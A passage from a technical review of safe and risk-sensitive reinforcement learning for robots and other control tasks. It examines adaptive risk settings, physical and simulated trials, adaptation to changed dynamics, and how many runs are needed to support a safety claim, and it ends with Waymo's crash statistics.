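Their method, Automatic Risk Adaptation (ARA), makes the agent cautious in unfamiliar states. A network with fixed random parameters assigns arbitrary numbers to each state, and a second network learns to predict those numbers in the states that the agent visits. Its prediction error u is small in familiar states and large in new ones. After scaling u by its running average, ARA sets

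β = e^(−u)

A perfectly familiar state gives β = 1, a state with an average error gives 0.37, and one with twice that error gives 0.14.

On the four-legged robot, ARA's final return is at least 14% higher than that of any fixed setting, and on the hopper it is about equal to that of the best fixed setting. On a two-legged robot that crosses rough ground, ARA's failure rate eventually falls to a quarter of the risk-neutral agent's and a seventh of that of agents with a fixed β, although the fixed settings of 0.5 and 0.75 earn more reward than ARA. All these results are averages over five training runs, and none of these robots has to choose a route.

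With ARA, users no longer have to choose β, but they do have to choose the formula that sets it. When Schubert and colleagues replace e^(−u) with 1 − u or 1 − u², the four-legged robot hardly improves after the first 200,000 steps. In some runs with constant friction and mass, ARA also keeps β low, which makes the robot too cautious to explore enough to learn to walk well.

*DRL-ORA* (2023) bases its risk level on the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings and adjusts that level as learning progresses. But unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to danger. A robot that relied on it would be risk-neutral on a wet patch it had crossed a thousand times and would slow down in a new but empty corridor.

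### Weighing every outcome

Zhang and colleagues propose Preference-Augmented Implicit Quantile Networks (PAIQN), a method that does not use β. CVaR gives equal weight to the lowest quantiles and none to the rest, whereas PAIQN can give each quantile its own weight. During training, PAIQN draws the weights at random so that the agent tries actions suited to different attitudes to risk, and gradually makes the weights equal.

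After training, PAIQN gives each action the lowest score that any reasonable weights would produce:

Q_ρ(s, a) = min over w of Σₖ wₖ Zₖ(s, a), subject to Σₖ wₖ log(K wₖ) ≤ ρ

Here Zₖ is the k-th of K = 64 quantiles, the weights wₖ add up to 1, and ρ limits how much they can differ from equal weights. In the solution, wₖ is proportional to exp(−λZₖ), with λ as large as ρ permits. This gives bad outcomes more weight than good ones without ignoring the good ones.

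This method is only mildly cautious at the chosen values of ρ. For small ρ, the score is roughly the mean minus √(2ρ) standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues use ρ = 0.005 for a simulated boat, which subtracts about 0.1 standard deviations, and ρ = 0.0001 for a simulated drone, which subtracts about 0.014. By comparison, if returns are normally distributed, CVaR subtracts 0.42 standard deviations at β = 0.75 and 1.27 at β = 0.25.

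The boat test adapts Lin and colleagues' task, with currents the boat cannot sense. The table gives results across 150 layouts of the hardest version, which has ten obstacles and eight vortices. Leaving the map counts as a collision.

| Setting after training | IQN: success | PAIQN: success | PAIQN: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.25 | 17% | 9% | 91% |
| β = 0.5 | 43% | 83% | 17% |
| β = 0.75 | 67% | 81% | 18% |
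| β = 1 | 73% | 83% | 18% |
| β from the nearest obstacle's distance | 74% | 80% | 20% |
| β from the spread of bad outcomes | 65% | 72% | 27% |
| Worst-case weights | – | 87% | 13% |

β = 0.25 should be the most cautious setting, but it is by far the most dangerous. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to CVaR discarding three quarters of the predicted outcomes. Another reason may be that the predictions don't match how the boat drives at this setting. Both networks learn what happens if the boat drives in a risk-neutral or nearly risk-neutral way after each action, but at β = 0.25 it drives quite differently. Choi's critic avoids this mismatch by taking β as an input. In the easiest version of the task, PAIQN's few successful trips take 146 seconds on average at β = 0.25, compared with 34 at β = 1, so some of the "collisions" may be boats that made slow progress until the current carried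 them off the map.

Most of PAIQN's advantage comes from its training. At β = 1, it succeeds in 83% of runs, compared with 73% for the IQN. The worst-case weights reduce collisions from 27 to 20 in 150 runs. This reduction could be due to chance, although PAIQN with these weights also has the fewest collisions in the two easier versions.

The reason the training helps is less clear. In the boat task, the random weights make up only 1% of the mixture after 500,000 steps. They have the most influence in the first few thousand steps, when the boat chooses most of its actions at random anyway.

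Indoors, the simulated drone reaches its goal in 84% of flights with PAIQN and the worst-case weights, compared with 70% for an IQN with its best fixed β. The collision rates, 7.0% for PAIQN and 6.2% for the IQN, differ little given the variation between test sets. PAIQN succeeds more often because fewer of its flights end without either reaching the goal or crashing. The collision rate is lowest, at 5.2%, when PAIQN uses the distance rule that Zhang and colleagues criticise, but only 76% of those flights succeed.

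### Who should choose the caution

The best argument for letting the agent choose β is that the drone's surroundings change within a second, too fast for anyone else to adjust it. An operator who picks one β for the whole flight has to accept either collisions in cluttered areas or wasted time in open ones. The operator would also have to know in advance how cluttered the route is, as Liu's results show.

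But sensors can only help the agent estimate how likely a collision is, not decide how much delay to accept to avoid one. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners who agree on how good two restaurants are and on the chance of getting a table at each. One gambles on the better restaurant and the other takes the safe booking. An assistant that knew only the facts they agree on could not tell which option each diner would prefer.

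Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish AI agents that copy their user's attitude to risk from ready-made tools whose attitude to risk the developer sets or restricts. A navigating robot arguably belongs to the second kind, because the people it might hit did not choose its settings. In both cases, a person remains responsible for the level of risk aversion. Clatterbuck and colleagues also warn that reckless agents could cause harm for which nobody can be held accountable, and a robot that sets its own β would make this more likely.

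The automatic methods still depend on human choices. Someone chose ARA's formula and the range of β for Liu's drone. Zhang and colleagues selected ρ using separate test scenarios, and the value for the boat is 50 times the value for the drone. These settings determine how cautious the robot is overall, but are harder for an operator to interpret than β.

A better approach is for the operator to set the total risk and the agent to decide where to take it. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *DiffCVaR*, with a controller for a robot in a moving crowd. The operator sets a risk budget for each step, and the policy divides it among the three nearest obstacles. A safety layer then makes the smallest change to the robot's command that keeps each obstacle's risk within its share.

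Here CVaR is a constraint instead of a score, so it does limit a probability. The constraint applies to a quantity that is negative when the robot is closing in on an obstacle too fast, and it requires the average of the worst fraction β of values to be at least zero. If more than a fraction β of the values were negative, that average would be negative too. The constraint therefore keeps the probability of closing in too fast at or below β, provided the model of how people move is correct. In the experiments, the simulator supplies that model.

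With 20 people in the crowd, the robot collides in 2.6% of 500 test runs when the policy distributes the risk, compared with 7.6% for a version with fixed risk levels. But the risk budget is 0.5 per step, which guarantees only a (1 − 0.5)ᴷ probability of avoiding collisions over K steps. A 95% guarantee for a ten-second trip of 100 steps would need a budget of about 0.0005. The safety layer may also relax its constraints when no command satisfies them.

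The collision rate therefore still depends on the surroundings. With 30 people and the same budget, it rises to 7.8%. Wang and colleagues report no results for other budgets, so their experiments don't show whether lowering the budget would reduce collisions.

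## Trials on physical robots, recorded traffic and changed conditions

Nearly all the results so far come from simulators, where collisions are harmless and extra runs are easy to do. Choi and colleagues also tested their risk-conditioned policies on a robot in a real office, at more than one setting of β.

### An office course at several settings

The robot has four depth cameras on its front, and the program converts their readings into the narrow field of view used in the simulated tests. The policies were trained only in simulation. The course is 53.7 metres long, and each agent drives it once in each direction.

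Choi and colleagues test one adjustable policy (RC-DSAC) for each of two risk measures. The first measure is CVaR. The second is a power-law measure that counts every predicted outcome but gives more weight to bad ones. The weight on the u-quantile is 2(1 − u) at β = −1 and 3(1 − u)² at β = −2, the more cautious setting. DSAC is the same kind of algorithm but does not take β as an input, so it needs a separately trained policy for each value of β. SAC is an ordinary risk-neutral algorithm.

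| Agent | Setting | Collisions: forward, reverse | Time: forward, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC-DSAC | CVaR, β = 0.25 | 0, 0 | 107 s, 114 s |
| RC-DSAC | CVaR, β = 0.75 | 0, 1 | 112 s, 109 s |
| RC-DSAC | Power law, β = −2 | 0, 0 | 110 s, 116 s |
| RC-DSAC | Power law, β = −1 | 0, 1 | 107 s, 107 s |
| DSAC | CVaR, β = 0.25 | 0, 0 | 141 s, 128 s |
| DSAC | CVaR, β = 0.75 | 0, 0 | 104 s, 114 s |
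| DSAC | Power law, β = −2 | 0, 0 | 109 s, 104 s |
| DSAC | Power law, β = −1 | 0, 0 | 111 s, 104 s |
| SAC | None | 3, 2 | 115 s, 111 s |

The trial shows that a policy with an adjustable setting can transfer from the simulator to a real robot and drive it at a useful speed. The robot averaged 0.5 metres per second over a 107-second run, and its top speed is 0.6 metres per second.

These runs are much weaker evidence that β controls the risk of collision. Both of RC-DSAC's collisions happened at the less cautious settings, as expected if β works. But if β had no effect, two runs with a collision out of eight would both fall in the less cautious half 21% of the time. A robot with a 50% chance of collision on each run would also complete two runs without one 25% of the time.

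The times are also inconclusive. With CVaR, the two runs take a total of 221 seconds at both β = 0.25 and β = 0.75. With the power law, the cautious setting is about 6% slower. Only DSAC's separately trained policies show a clear loss of speed, with the more cautious CVaR policy taking 23% longer than the other.

DSAC had no collisions in its eight runs in the office trial, fewer than RC-DSAC. In simulation, with the same sensor view and the same four settings, DSAC had more, averaging 0.91 collisions per episode against 0.64 for RC-DSAC. The simulated averages are more reliable, at least for comparing the algorithms, because they come from 500 episodes per setting.

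SAC's five collisions are the most striking result, but besides being risk-neutral, SAC differs from the other agents in not predicting the spread of returns. RC-DSAC at β = 1 would have been a fairer risk-neutral comparison, but it did not drive the office course. In simulation it averaged 1.15 collisions, compared with 1.76 for SAC and 0.67 for RC-DSAC at β = 0.25, so both the algorithm and the level of caution seem to matter.

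### Newer physical trials

Physical trials that run one policy at several safety levels seem to be rare. Recent navigation work on adjusting caution after training, such as the work by Zhang and colleagues, still uses simulated environments.

The most closely related newer trial involves walking. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) train a family of policies for a four-legged robot, each with a different degree of risk aversion based on CVaR. On unfamiliar ground, a multi-armed bandit tries the policies and gradually favours the one with the highest return per episode. On a real Unitree Go2 robot, the bandit found the best policy for unknown terrain within two minutes. Zeng and Dixit also changed the dynamics, contacts, sensor noise and terrain in eight simulated settings, and report nearly twice the average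 and worst-case performance of other methods in unseen environments.

So a physical robot operated at several degrees of caution, but no one set a required level. The bandit would select a risky gait if it produced the highest return. It also has to try unsuitable policies before it can reject them, which may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a fall on rough ground but would be a bad way to learn how much room to leave a pedestrian.

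Other physical trials keep the safety requirement fixed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a two-armed TIAGo++ robot delivers a cup of water while a person looking at a phone reaches across for an orange. The robot must meet its distance constraints at every step. Near the edge of the permitted region, the method changes the robot's actions so that it moves along the edge instead of crossing it, and it leaves actions farther away unchanged. The physical trials cover manipulation and interaction with people, but the navigation tests are simulated.

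### Recorded ships in the Singapore Strait

Brahmanage and Kumar test BCRL, their offline method with an adjustable budget, on data from about two years of position reports that ships broadcast in the Singapore Strait. The data contain about 125,000 trajectories of tankers and cargo vessels, with one position every ten seconds. They train on four fifths of the data and evaluate on the rest.

The policy receives the last five positions, speeds and headings of its own ship and nearby ships. It chooses how far to move and turn in the next ten seconds. The reward is 100 for coming within 200 metres of the goal, and the cost is 1 for every step within 555 metres of another ship, a distance that maritime experts regard as close quarters.

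Brahmanage and Kumar test the policy in simulation, not on a real ship. One simulated vessel starts from a recorded position and follows the policy, while all the others replay their recorded tracks. The evaluation uses the most congested fifth of the scenarios, with three training runs and 100 episodes for each. The table compares BCRL with the recorded captains and three other offline methods.

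| | Reached the goal | Share of steps at close quarters | Average distance from the captain's track | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded captains | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 m | 4.4 m/s |
| BCRL | 0.88 | 0.26 | 52 m | 3.7 m/s |
| CAPS | 0.73 | 0.23 | 87 m | 5.7 m/s |
| LSPC | 0.23 | 0.17 | 252 m | 8.5 m/s |
| CCAC | 0.00 | 0.11 | 371 m | 21.4 m/s |

BCRL reaches the goal more often than the other methods and stays closest to what the captains did. Its close-quarters rate is 0.26, compared with 0.30 for the captains. On a 20-minute trip, that means a little over five minutes within 555 metres of another ship instead of six. The standard deviation of BCRL's rate is 0.03, so the improvement is not much larger than the noise.

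Brahmanage and Kumar describe the rate as a coarse indicator and note that it can include cases where no collision was imminent. A vessel can also lower its rate by leaving the busy lanes. CCAC has the lowest rate but never arrives, and its average speed is about 42 knots, which is unrealistic for a tanker. The simulator evidently lets ships move in ways their engines and weight would not allow.

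Replaying the other ships' recorded tracks can also favor a policy that stays near the real captain's track. A recorded ship may have turned to make room for the captain, and it repeats that turn in the simulation. If the policy takes a different but sensible route, it may meet ships that make no attempt to avoid it.

Even so, the test is harder in some respects than avoiding the circular hazards in Safety Gym, because the traffic density and crossing routes are real. It supports the claim that BCRL can learn a plausible route from records of what people did. It provides little evidence about adjustable safety, because Brahmanage and Kumar report no comparison between budgets for this task. A harbour authority would want to know whether halving the budget halves the time ships spend close to each other, and how many ships would then fail to arrive.

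### A new requirement or a new floor

Papers use the word "adaptation" both for meeting a new safety limit and for coping with changed conditions. Suppose the robot in the room meets a limit of 25 wet steps per run. Its owner might lower the limit to 5, which is a stricter demand on the same floor. Or a cleaner might polish the floor, so that the robot slides further and may no longer meet the original limit.

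The new limit and the polish require different abilities. The owner gives the robot the new limit, so the policy only needs to have learned what to do with that number. The robot receives no information about the polish, so it has to detect that its movements no longer have their usual effect and change its behaviour before it slides into something.

A policy can adapt to different safety limits without being able to adapt to changed conditions. A robot that obeys every limit on the floor it was trained on may break all of them on a different floor, because it learned which actions stay within each limit only on the first.

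### A model car with a chair in tow

*Safe Deep Policy Adaptation* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2023) tests adaptation to new physics on a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled racing car. The car has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle in the middle. In some runs it drags a cardboard box or a chair, neither of which appeared in training.

The SafeDPA method starts in a simulator that applies random drag to the car. One network learns to predict the car's next state from its current state, the action and a short code for the physical conditions. Another learns to infer that code from the car's recent states and actions, because the code is not directly available on a real car. SafeDPA then adjusts its predictions using a small amount of real driving, in which the car circles on open ground with nothing attached. The real data amount to 0.1% of the simulated data, or 20,000 examples, which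 is about 17 minutes of driving at 20 commands a second.

On the road, a filter checks each command from the policy. It uses a control barrier function h, which is positive when the car is safe, and requires

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(current state) + ε

If h is the distance to the obstacle and η is 0.1, a car one metre away must still be at least 0.9 metres away after the next step, plus the margin ε. The filter makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies this condition. Xiao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe if ε is large enough to cover the worst errors in the predictions, though they acknowledge that exact bounds on those errors are hard to find. (Their theorem prints the margin with a minus sign, which would loosen the filter, but the optimisation problem has the plus sign.)

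The table gives the safety rate and then the success rate. RMA-P is an adaptive policy without a filter, trained with a penalty for collisions.

| Method | Nothing attached | Box | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPA | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.80 |
| SafeDPA without real driving data | 0.34 / 1.00 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.45 / 1.00 |
| RMA-P | 0.25 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.25 / 1.00 |

SafeDPA was the safest of the three in every condition. Without the small amount of real data, the program overestimated how far the car would travel, and its predictions were about ten times less accurate. RMA-P always reached the goal but was unsafe in most runs, which is a good reason to report success and safety separately.

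The abstract's claim of a 300% increase in safety holds only for the chair, where the rate rises from 0.25 to 1.00. Averaged over the three conditions, the rate rises from 0.33 to 0.88, an increase of 165%. Xiao and colleagues do not state how many runs these rates come from. They also show the car dragging a heavier chair but give no rates for it.

SafeDPA is least safe when the car has nothing attached, even though it collected its real data in that setup. Dragging a load may make the car safer by slowing it down, or there may have been too few runs to measure the difference. Either way, the bare car's unsafe rate of one in four means that some condition of the theorem did not hold in practice.

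The car's task is also easier than the office robot's. A motion-capture system in the room supplies the car's position, and the obstacle stands in the same place as in the simulator, so only the physics differs. The margin ε and the setting η both affect how cautious the filter is. An operator could in principle adjust them, but the published trials do not test this.

In a simulated Safety Gym task, Xiao and colleagues push the robot with a steady force from different directions. SafeDPA has a safety rate of 97.5% in this task. Two standard algorithms without constraints reach the goal slightly more often but often break the safety rules.

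### Hidden changes on the benchmark tasks

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method that adapts its safety filter in a similar way. The paper tests it on the Goal, Button, Push and Circle tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, with the Point and Car robots. At the start of each episode, the simulator changes gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction without giving the robot the new values.

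Their program predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions it learned beforehand:

predicted next state = Σ bᵢ gᵢ(s, a)

The functions gᵢ stay fixed. As the robot moves, the program recalculates the weights bᵢ to fit the robot's recent movements, which takes little computation. The policy receives these weights as an extra input describing the current physics.

When the robot is close enough to a hazard to reach it soon, the shield draws several candidate actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It allows for prediction errors by using conformal prediction, which sets a margin, Γ, from the size of past errors. With an allowed failure rate of 2% and 99 past errors, the basic version of conformal prediction sets Γ at the 98th smallest error. The version in the shield keeps adjusting Γ as conditions change. An action passes if its predicted clearance is more than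 2Γ, which covers errors about both the robot and its surroundings. If no action passes, the shield takes the one with the best score.

The accompanying theorem limits the long-run share of unsafe steps to

δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

where δ is the allowed failure rate and ε̄ reflects how often the shield finds no safe action. With δ = 0.02 and ε̄ = 0, the limit is 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. If ε̄ is 0.05, it rises to 69. The theorem does not say how large ε̄ is for a given robot, so it cannot guarantee much in advance.

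In training, the five hidden values range from 0.3 to 1.7. The tests use values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5, and more obstacles. Each method has three training runs, and each trained policy runs for 100 test episodes. The six competing algorithms receive the true hidden values as inputs, an advantage that no real robot would have.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues plot return against the share of unsafe steps. Their full method, which also steers the policy away from unsafe actions during training, achieves high return with few unsafe steps on all four tasks. CPO and Sauté RL also stay fairly safe under the new physics but have lower returns, and the results of the other algorithms vary widely. The shield has to run its checks in 7% to 29% of steps, which makes an episode take 5% to 45% longer to compute.

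These tests are better evidence about changed physics than SafeDPA's car in one respect, because they include many layouts and conditions. However, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested the method only in simulation, which is the usual weakness of these benchmarks. All the policies train with a cost limit of zero. A user could apparently change the failure rate δ after training, but it stays at 2% in the main experiments, so they do not show whether the number of unsafe steps would change with it.

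### From one simulated patient to the next

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) is the most direct study of whether safety carries over to unseen cases. It uses simulated diabetes care instead of robots, with a program that recommends insulin doses and meals. Patients differ in how strongly insulin affects them and how fast they absorb food, and the program cannot observe these differences directly.

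The study covers eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, three combinations of diabetes type and treatment, and three age groups, for 72 settings. Kwon, Lamp and Feng train the program on one simulated patient in each group and test it on nine others. Training episodes last one day, and test episodes last seven. The main measure is time in range, the share of time in which blood glucose is neither too low (below 70 mg/dL) nor too high (above 180 mg/dL).

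On the unseen patients, time in range falls by more than 10%, and an index of clinical risk rises. The drop appears across diabetes types, age groups and families of algorithms, so a better training method of the same kind would probably not remove it. The drop is consistent with the theory, whose guarantees cover only the training environment.

It is unclear how large the drop would be for a robot. Training on a single patient is a severe test. The simulators for SafeDPA and Adaptive Shielding varied the physics throughout training, and a program trained on 50 patients might have lost much less. Kwon, Lamp and Feng also argue that medicine is harder than robotics here, because the differences between patients are hidden and structural, and because retraining by trial and error is unethical.

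The result still matters for adjustable policies. When conditions change, a policy that takes a cost limit as an input may still become more careful as the limit falls, yet exceed every limit it is given. Liu's simulated drone had much the same problem, colliding more often at the same β when there were more obstacles.

A shield recovers much of the lost safety without retraining. It takes the policy's most likely recommendations, forecasts the patient's glucose after each one, and lowers the probability of those predicted to take glucose out of range. The shield raises time in range by 13% to 14% for strong methods such as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

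This shield calls for sugar and blocks insulin when glucose is below 60, and checks the forecasts when it is 80 or above. It does neither between 60 and 80, because small errors in that range made it repeatedly recommend emergency sugar. The patient therefore depends on the original policy alone in that range, even though some of those readings already count as too low.

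## How many runs a safety claim needs, and how to test adaptation

In Choi and colleagues' office trial, the adjustable policy drove the course twice at β = 0.25 without a collision. The strength of such evidence depends mainly on the number of runs and can be calculated with a short formula.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose every run has the same probability p of failing, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

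(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Any higher failure rate would produce a record with no failures less than one time in 20. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

Two runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. Brahmanage and Kumar tested each cost limit with 20 episodes for each of three trained policies. Even if none of those 60 episodes had contained a violation, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 5%. The 500 evaluations by Paternain and colleagues could at best give a bound of 0.6%, which is six times the failure rate that a safety level of 0.999 allows.

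The table shows how many runs a tester needs to confirm a given level of whole-run safety with 95% confidence.

| Required safety | Runs needed if none fails | Runs needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The tester has to choose a row and column before starting. A tester who plans 2,995 runs, sees a failure and then continues to 4,740 gives the policy two chances to pass, so the real confidence is below 95%.

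A policy that only just meets the requirement will nearly always fail this test. A policy with half the permitted failure rate, 1 in 2,000, has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

The runs must also be independent. If a policy makes no random choices and always starts from the same spot on a fixed map, it may repeat the same run every time, and 3,000 repetitions then count as one run. Choi's simulated tests used ten episodes in each of 50 environments, which is equivalent to between 50 and 500 independent runs, depending on how similar the episodes in each environment are.

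On a real robot, 3,000 runs of the office course would take about 90 hours of driving, but a simulator can run that many episodes in minutes or less, so computing time is a poor reason to stop at 20. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of safe navigation and locomotion tasks that run on a graphics processor, and reports about a million steps per second on the Goal task. At that speed, 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps take three seconds. Safety-Gymnasium reached 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second on the same hardware, so it would need at most 17 minutes.

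Testers can also save runs by concentrating on dangerous conditions. Suppose the floor is wet on 1% of trips. After 300 clean runs on wet floors, the failure rate there is at most about 1%, so wet floors cause a failure on at most about one trip in 10,000. An equally tight bound from randomly chosen trips would take 30,000 clean runs. But testers have to think of wet floors as a danger and know how often they occur.

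### Many episodes, few training runs

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It determines the network's initial values and the chance events during training, so the same algorithm can produce very different policies when run with different seeds.

Running one trained policy for three thousand episodes measures the safety of that policy, which is enough for an owner who will install it. A research paper usually makes the broader claim that its training method produces safe policies, and each training run is a single trial of that claim. By the same bound, if three training runs all produce safe policies, up to 63% of future runs could still produce an unsafe one. The figure is 45% for five runs and 26% for ten.

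*Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) extends PPO-Lagrangian with signals from a network that links images to text, and trains each version with ten seeds on its hardest simulated driving task. The new method reduced the share of episodes classed as catastrophic from 31.6% to 19.4%. However, in 28.6% of its episodes the car had no cost and very little return, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. These passive episodes were concentrated in two of the ten seeds, so part of the improvement may come from two policies that learned to barely drive. Finding out whether two in ten is typical would require more training runs, not just more test episodes.

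Researchers disagree about how many seeds are enough. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and it narrowed slowly after that. They settled on ten seeds. *Position* (2024) puts the minimum at 100 for each algorithm and task.

Tomilin and colleagues based their recommendation on the width of the interval, while *Position* based its recommendation on how often the interval misses the true value. A narrow interval can still miss the true value. On two *CRAX* tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 did because the first three runs happened to agree.

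*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and warns that even 30 can be too few when results are heavily skewed. Safety results are often skewed, with many acceptable policies and a few terrible ones. Earlier, *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explained how the number of seeds affects the chance of a false conclusion, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) criticised papers for comparing averages from a handful of training runs without reporting the uncertainty in those averages.

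The usual formula for the interval, which *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) also uses, is

mean ± 1.96 σ/√n

where σ is the standard deviation across n seeds. With few seeds this interval is too narrow, because σ is itself a rough estimate. Suppose three policies have average costs of 12, 16 and 20. The mean is 16 and σ is 4, so the formula gives an upper end of 20.5, comfortably below a limit of 25. With three seeds the correct multiplier is 4.3 instead of 1.96, which moves the upper end to 25.9.

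Even a correct confidence interval describes only the mean over many training runs, and someone who trains a single policy may get one that performs far from that mean. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests tolerance intervals for this case, which are meant to contain a stated share of the trained policies, such as 90%.

### A good average and rare, severe failures

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measure how high the cost of a policy's worst episodes can be when its average cost is low. They train policies on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the usual cost limit of 25, run each policy for 100 episodes, and calculate its average cost over all the episodes and over the ten worst.

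On Point Push, their own method has an average cost of 20, but its worst tenth of episodes averages 204. A tenth of 204 is 20.4, so practically all of the cost comes from those episodes. On Point Goal, CPO has an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth averages 139. It also earns a return of only 2.9, while three other methods earn about 25. None of the standard methods they tested kept the average cost of the worst tenth within the limit on any navigation task.

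Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on Point Goal, including a remaining budget in the style of Sauté RL. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 and often got worse. Most of these results came from single training runs, so they are tentative. If they hold for adjustable policies, an operator who lowers the limit could get a robot that does less work and still has equally bad episodes. On locomotion tasks with a speed limit, several methods kept the worst tenth within the limit at a high return, so success on those tasks is weak evidence that a method will work on navigation.

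They call a method safe on a task only if every seed passes. On one walking task, their method passed on four of five seeds and narrowly failed on the fifth, at 28.3. This rule prevents an average from hiding a bad policy, but it also penalises researchers who run more seeds. SAC-Lagrangian passed on the same task, but it was run with only three seeds. Reporting the share of seeds that pass, with its uncertainty, would be fairer.

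The worst tenth of 100 episodes is still a small sample of ten. A failure that occurs on average once in 200 runs has a 61% chance of not appearing in any of the 100 episodes. For severe harms, the tester should therefore count failures separately and apply the 3/n bound to them.

### A fair test of adaptation

Testing adaptation means repeating these measurements at several required levels without retraining the policy. The levels should include some used in training, some between those, and some outside the training range. At least one should be very strict, since prediction errors matter most when the budget is close to zero. The levels must also be far enough apart that the best route differs between them.

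Plotting achieved safety against required safety shows the results most clearly. With cost limits, a policy that uses its whole allowance lies on the diagonal, and one that exceeds the limit lies above it. A flat line means the policy ignores the limit, even if every point is below the diagonal.

When failures are rare, it takes many runs to detect whether a policy responds to the required safety level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 5% to 1%, a tester needs about 280 runs at each level. A drop from 1% to 0.1% takes roughly 1,000 at each level. Testing several levels also gives a policy several chances to pass by luck. With five levels at 95% confidence each, the chance of at least one false pass can reach about 25%. Using 99% confidence at each level keeps that chance to about 5%, but it raises the upper bound on the failure rate after n runs without a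 failure from 3/n to 4.6/n. Showing a safety level of 0.999 then takes about 4,600 runs without a failure.

The results for each safety level have to stay separate. The figures below are invented and describe one adjustable policy trained at limits of 10, 20 and 40, along with separate policies that were each trained for one of those limits and meet it.

| Cost limit | Used in training | Average cost | Normalised cost | Reward | Reward of separate policy |
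|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 9 | 1.80 | 14.0 | 9.5 |
| 10 | Yes | 9 | 0.90 | 14.0 | 14.6 |
| 20 | Yes | 14 | 0.70 | 17.0 | 17.5 |
| 40 | Yes | 26 | 0.65 | 20.5 | 21.5 |
| 80 | No | 40 | 0.50 | 22.0 | 25.0 |

When the limit is 5, the policy's cost exceeds it by 80%. Its average normalised cost is 0.91, so it would look safe in a paper that reported only the average. The policy behaves exactly the same at 5 as at 10, the strictest limit used in training, so it would be no more cautious if an operator lowered the limit from 10 to 5 because children had entered the building.

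This failure is easy to detect with enough episodes. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 20, the average over 400 episodes has a standard error of 1, so an average cost of 9 is four standard errors above the limit of 5. The tester should make the same table for every training run, and add the share of episodes over the limit and the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes.

The last column shows how adjustability affects reward. At limits between 10 and 40, the adjustable policy loses 3% to 5% of the reward, which may be acceptable for replacing three policies with one. At 80 it loses 12% because it leaves half its allowance unused. Its higher reward at 5 is not an advantage, because it breaks the limit to get it.

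A fair comparison between an adjustable policy and separate ones requires tuning both equally carefully. In *CRAX*, changing one general training setting raised the reward of three constrained methods on Point Push from 25–34 to about 81, putting them ahead of a method that had outperformed them. A 5% difference between the two kinds of policy could easily come from a setting like this. The tester should also report how much experience each approach used.

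The test should also change the level during a run. Suppose the limit falls from 40 to 20 at step 500. A simulator can save its state at that step and continue from it twice, once with the old limit and once with the new. Over many pairs, any difference in cost after step 500 comes from the change of limit. If cost from before the change counts toward the new limit, the robot will sometimes have exceeded that limit already. The tester should count those cases separately and measure how much more cost the robot incurs.

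This part of the test will probably favour policies that track their remaining budget over policies trained with a constant limit within each episode. Raising the limit during a run is also worth testing, because a robot that stays overcautious after the danger has passed has also failed to adapt.

### Evidence from 271 million miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has far more operating experience than any trial described so far. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The company compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for where its cars drive most.

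| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With three events, the 95% upper bound is 7.75 crashes, or 0.029 per million miles, which is about a seventh of the human rate. The data therefore strongly support the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes on these streets.

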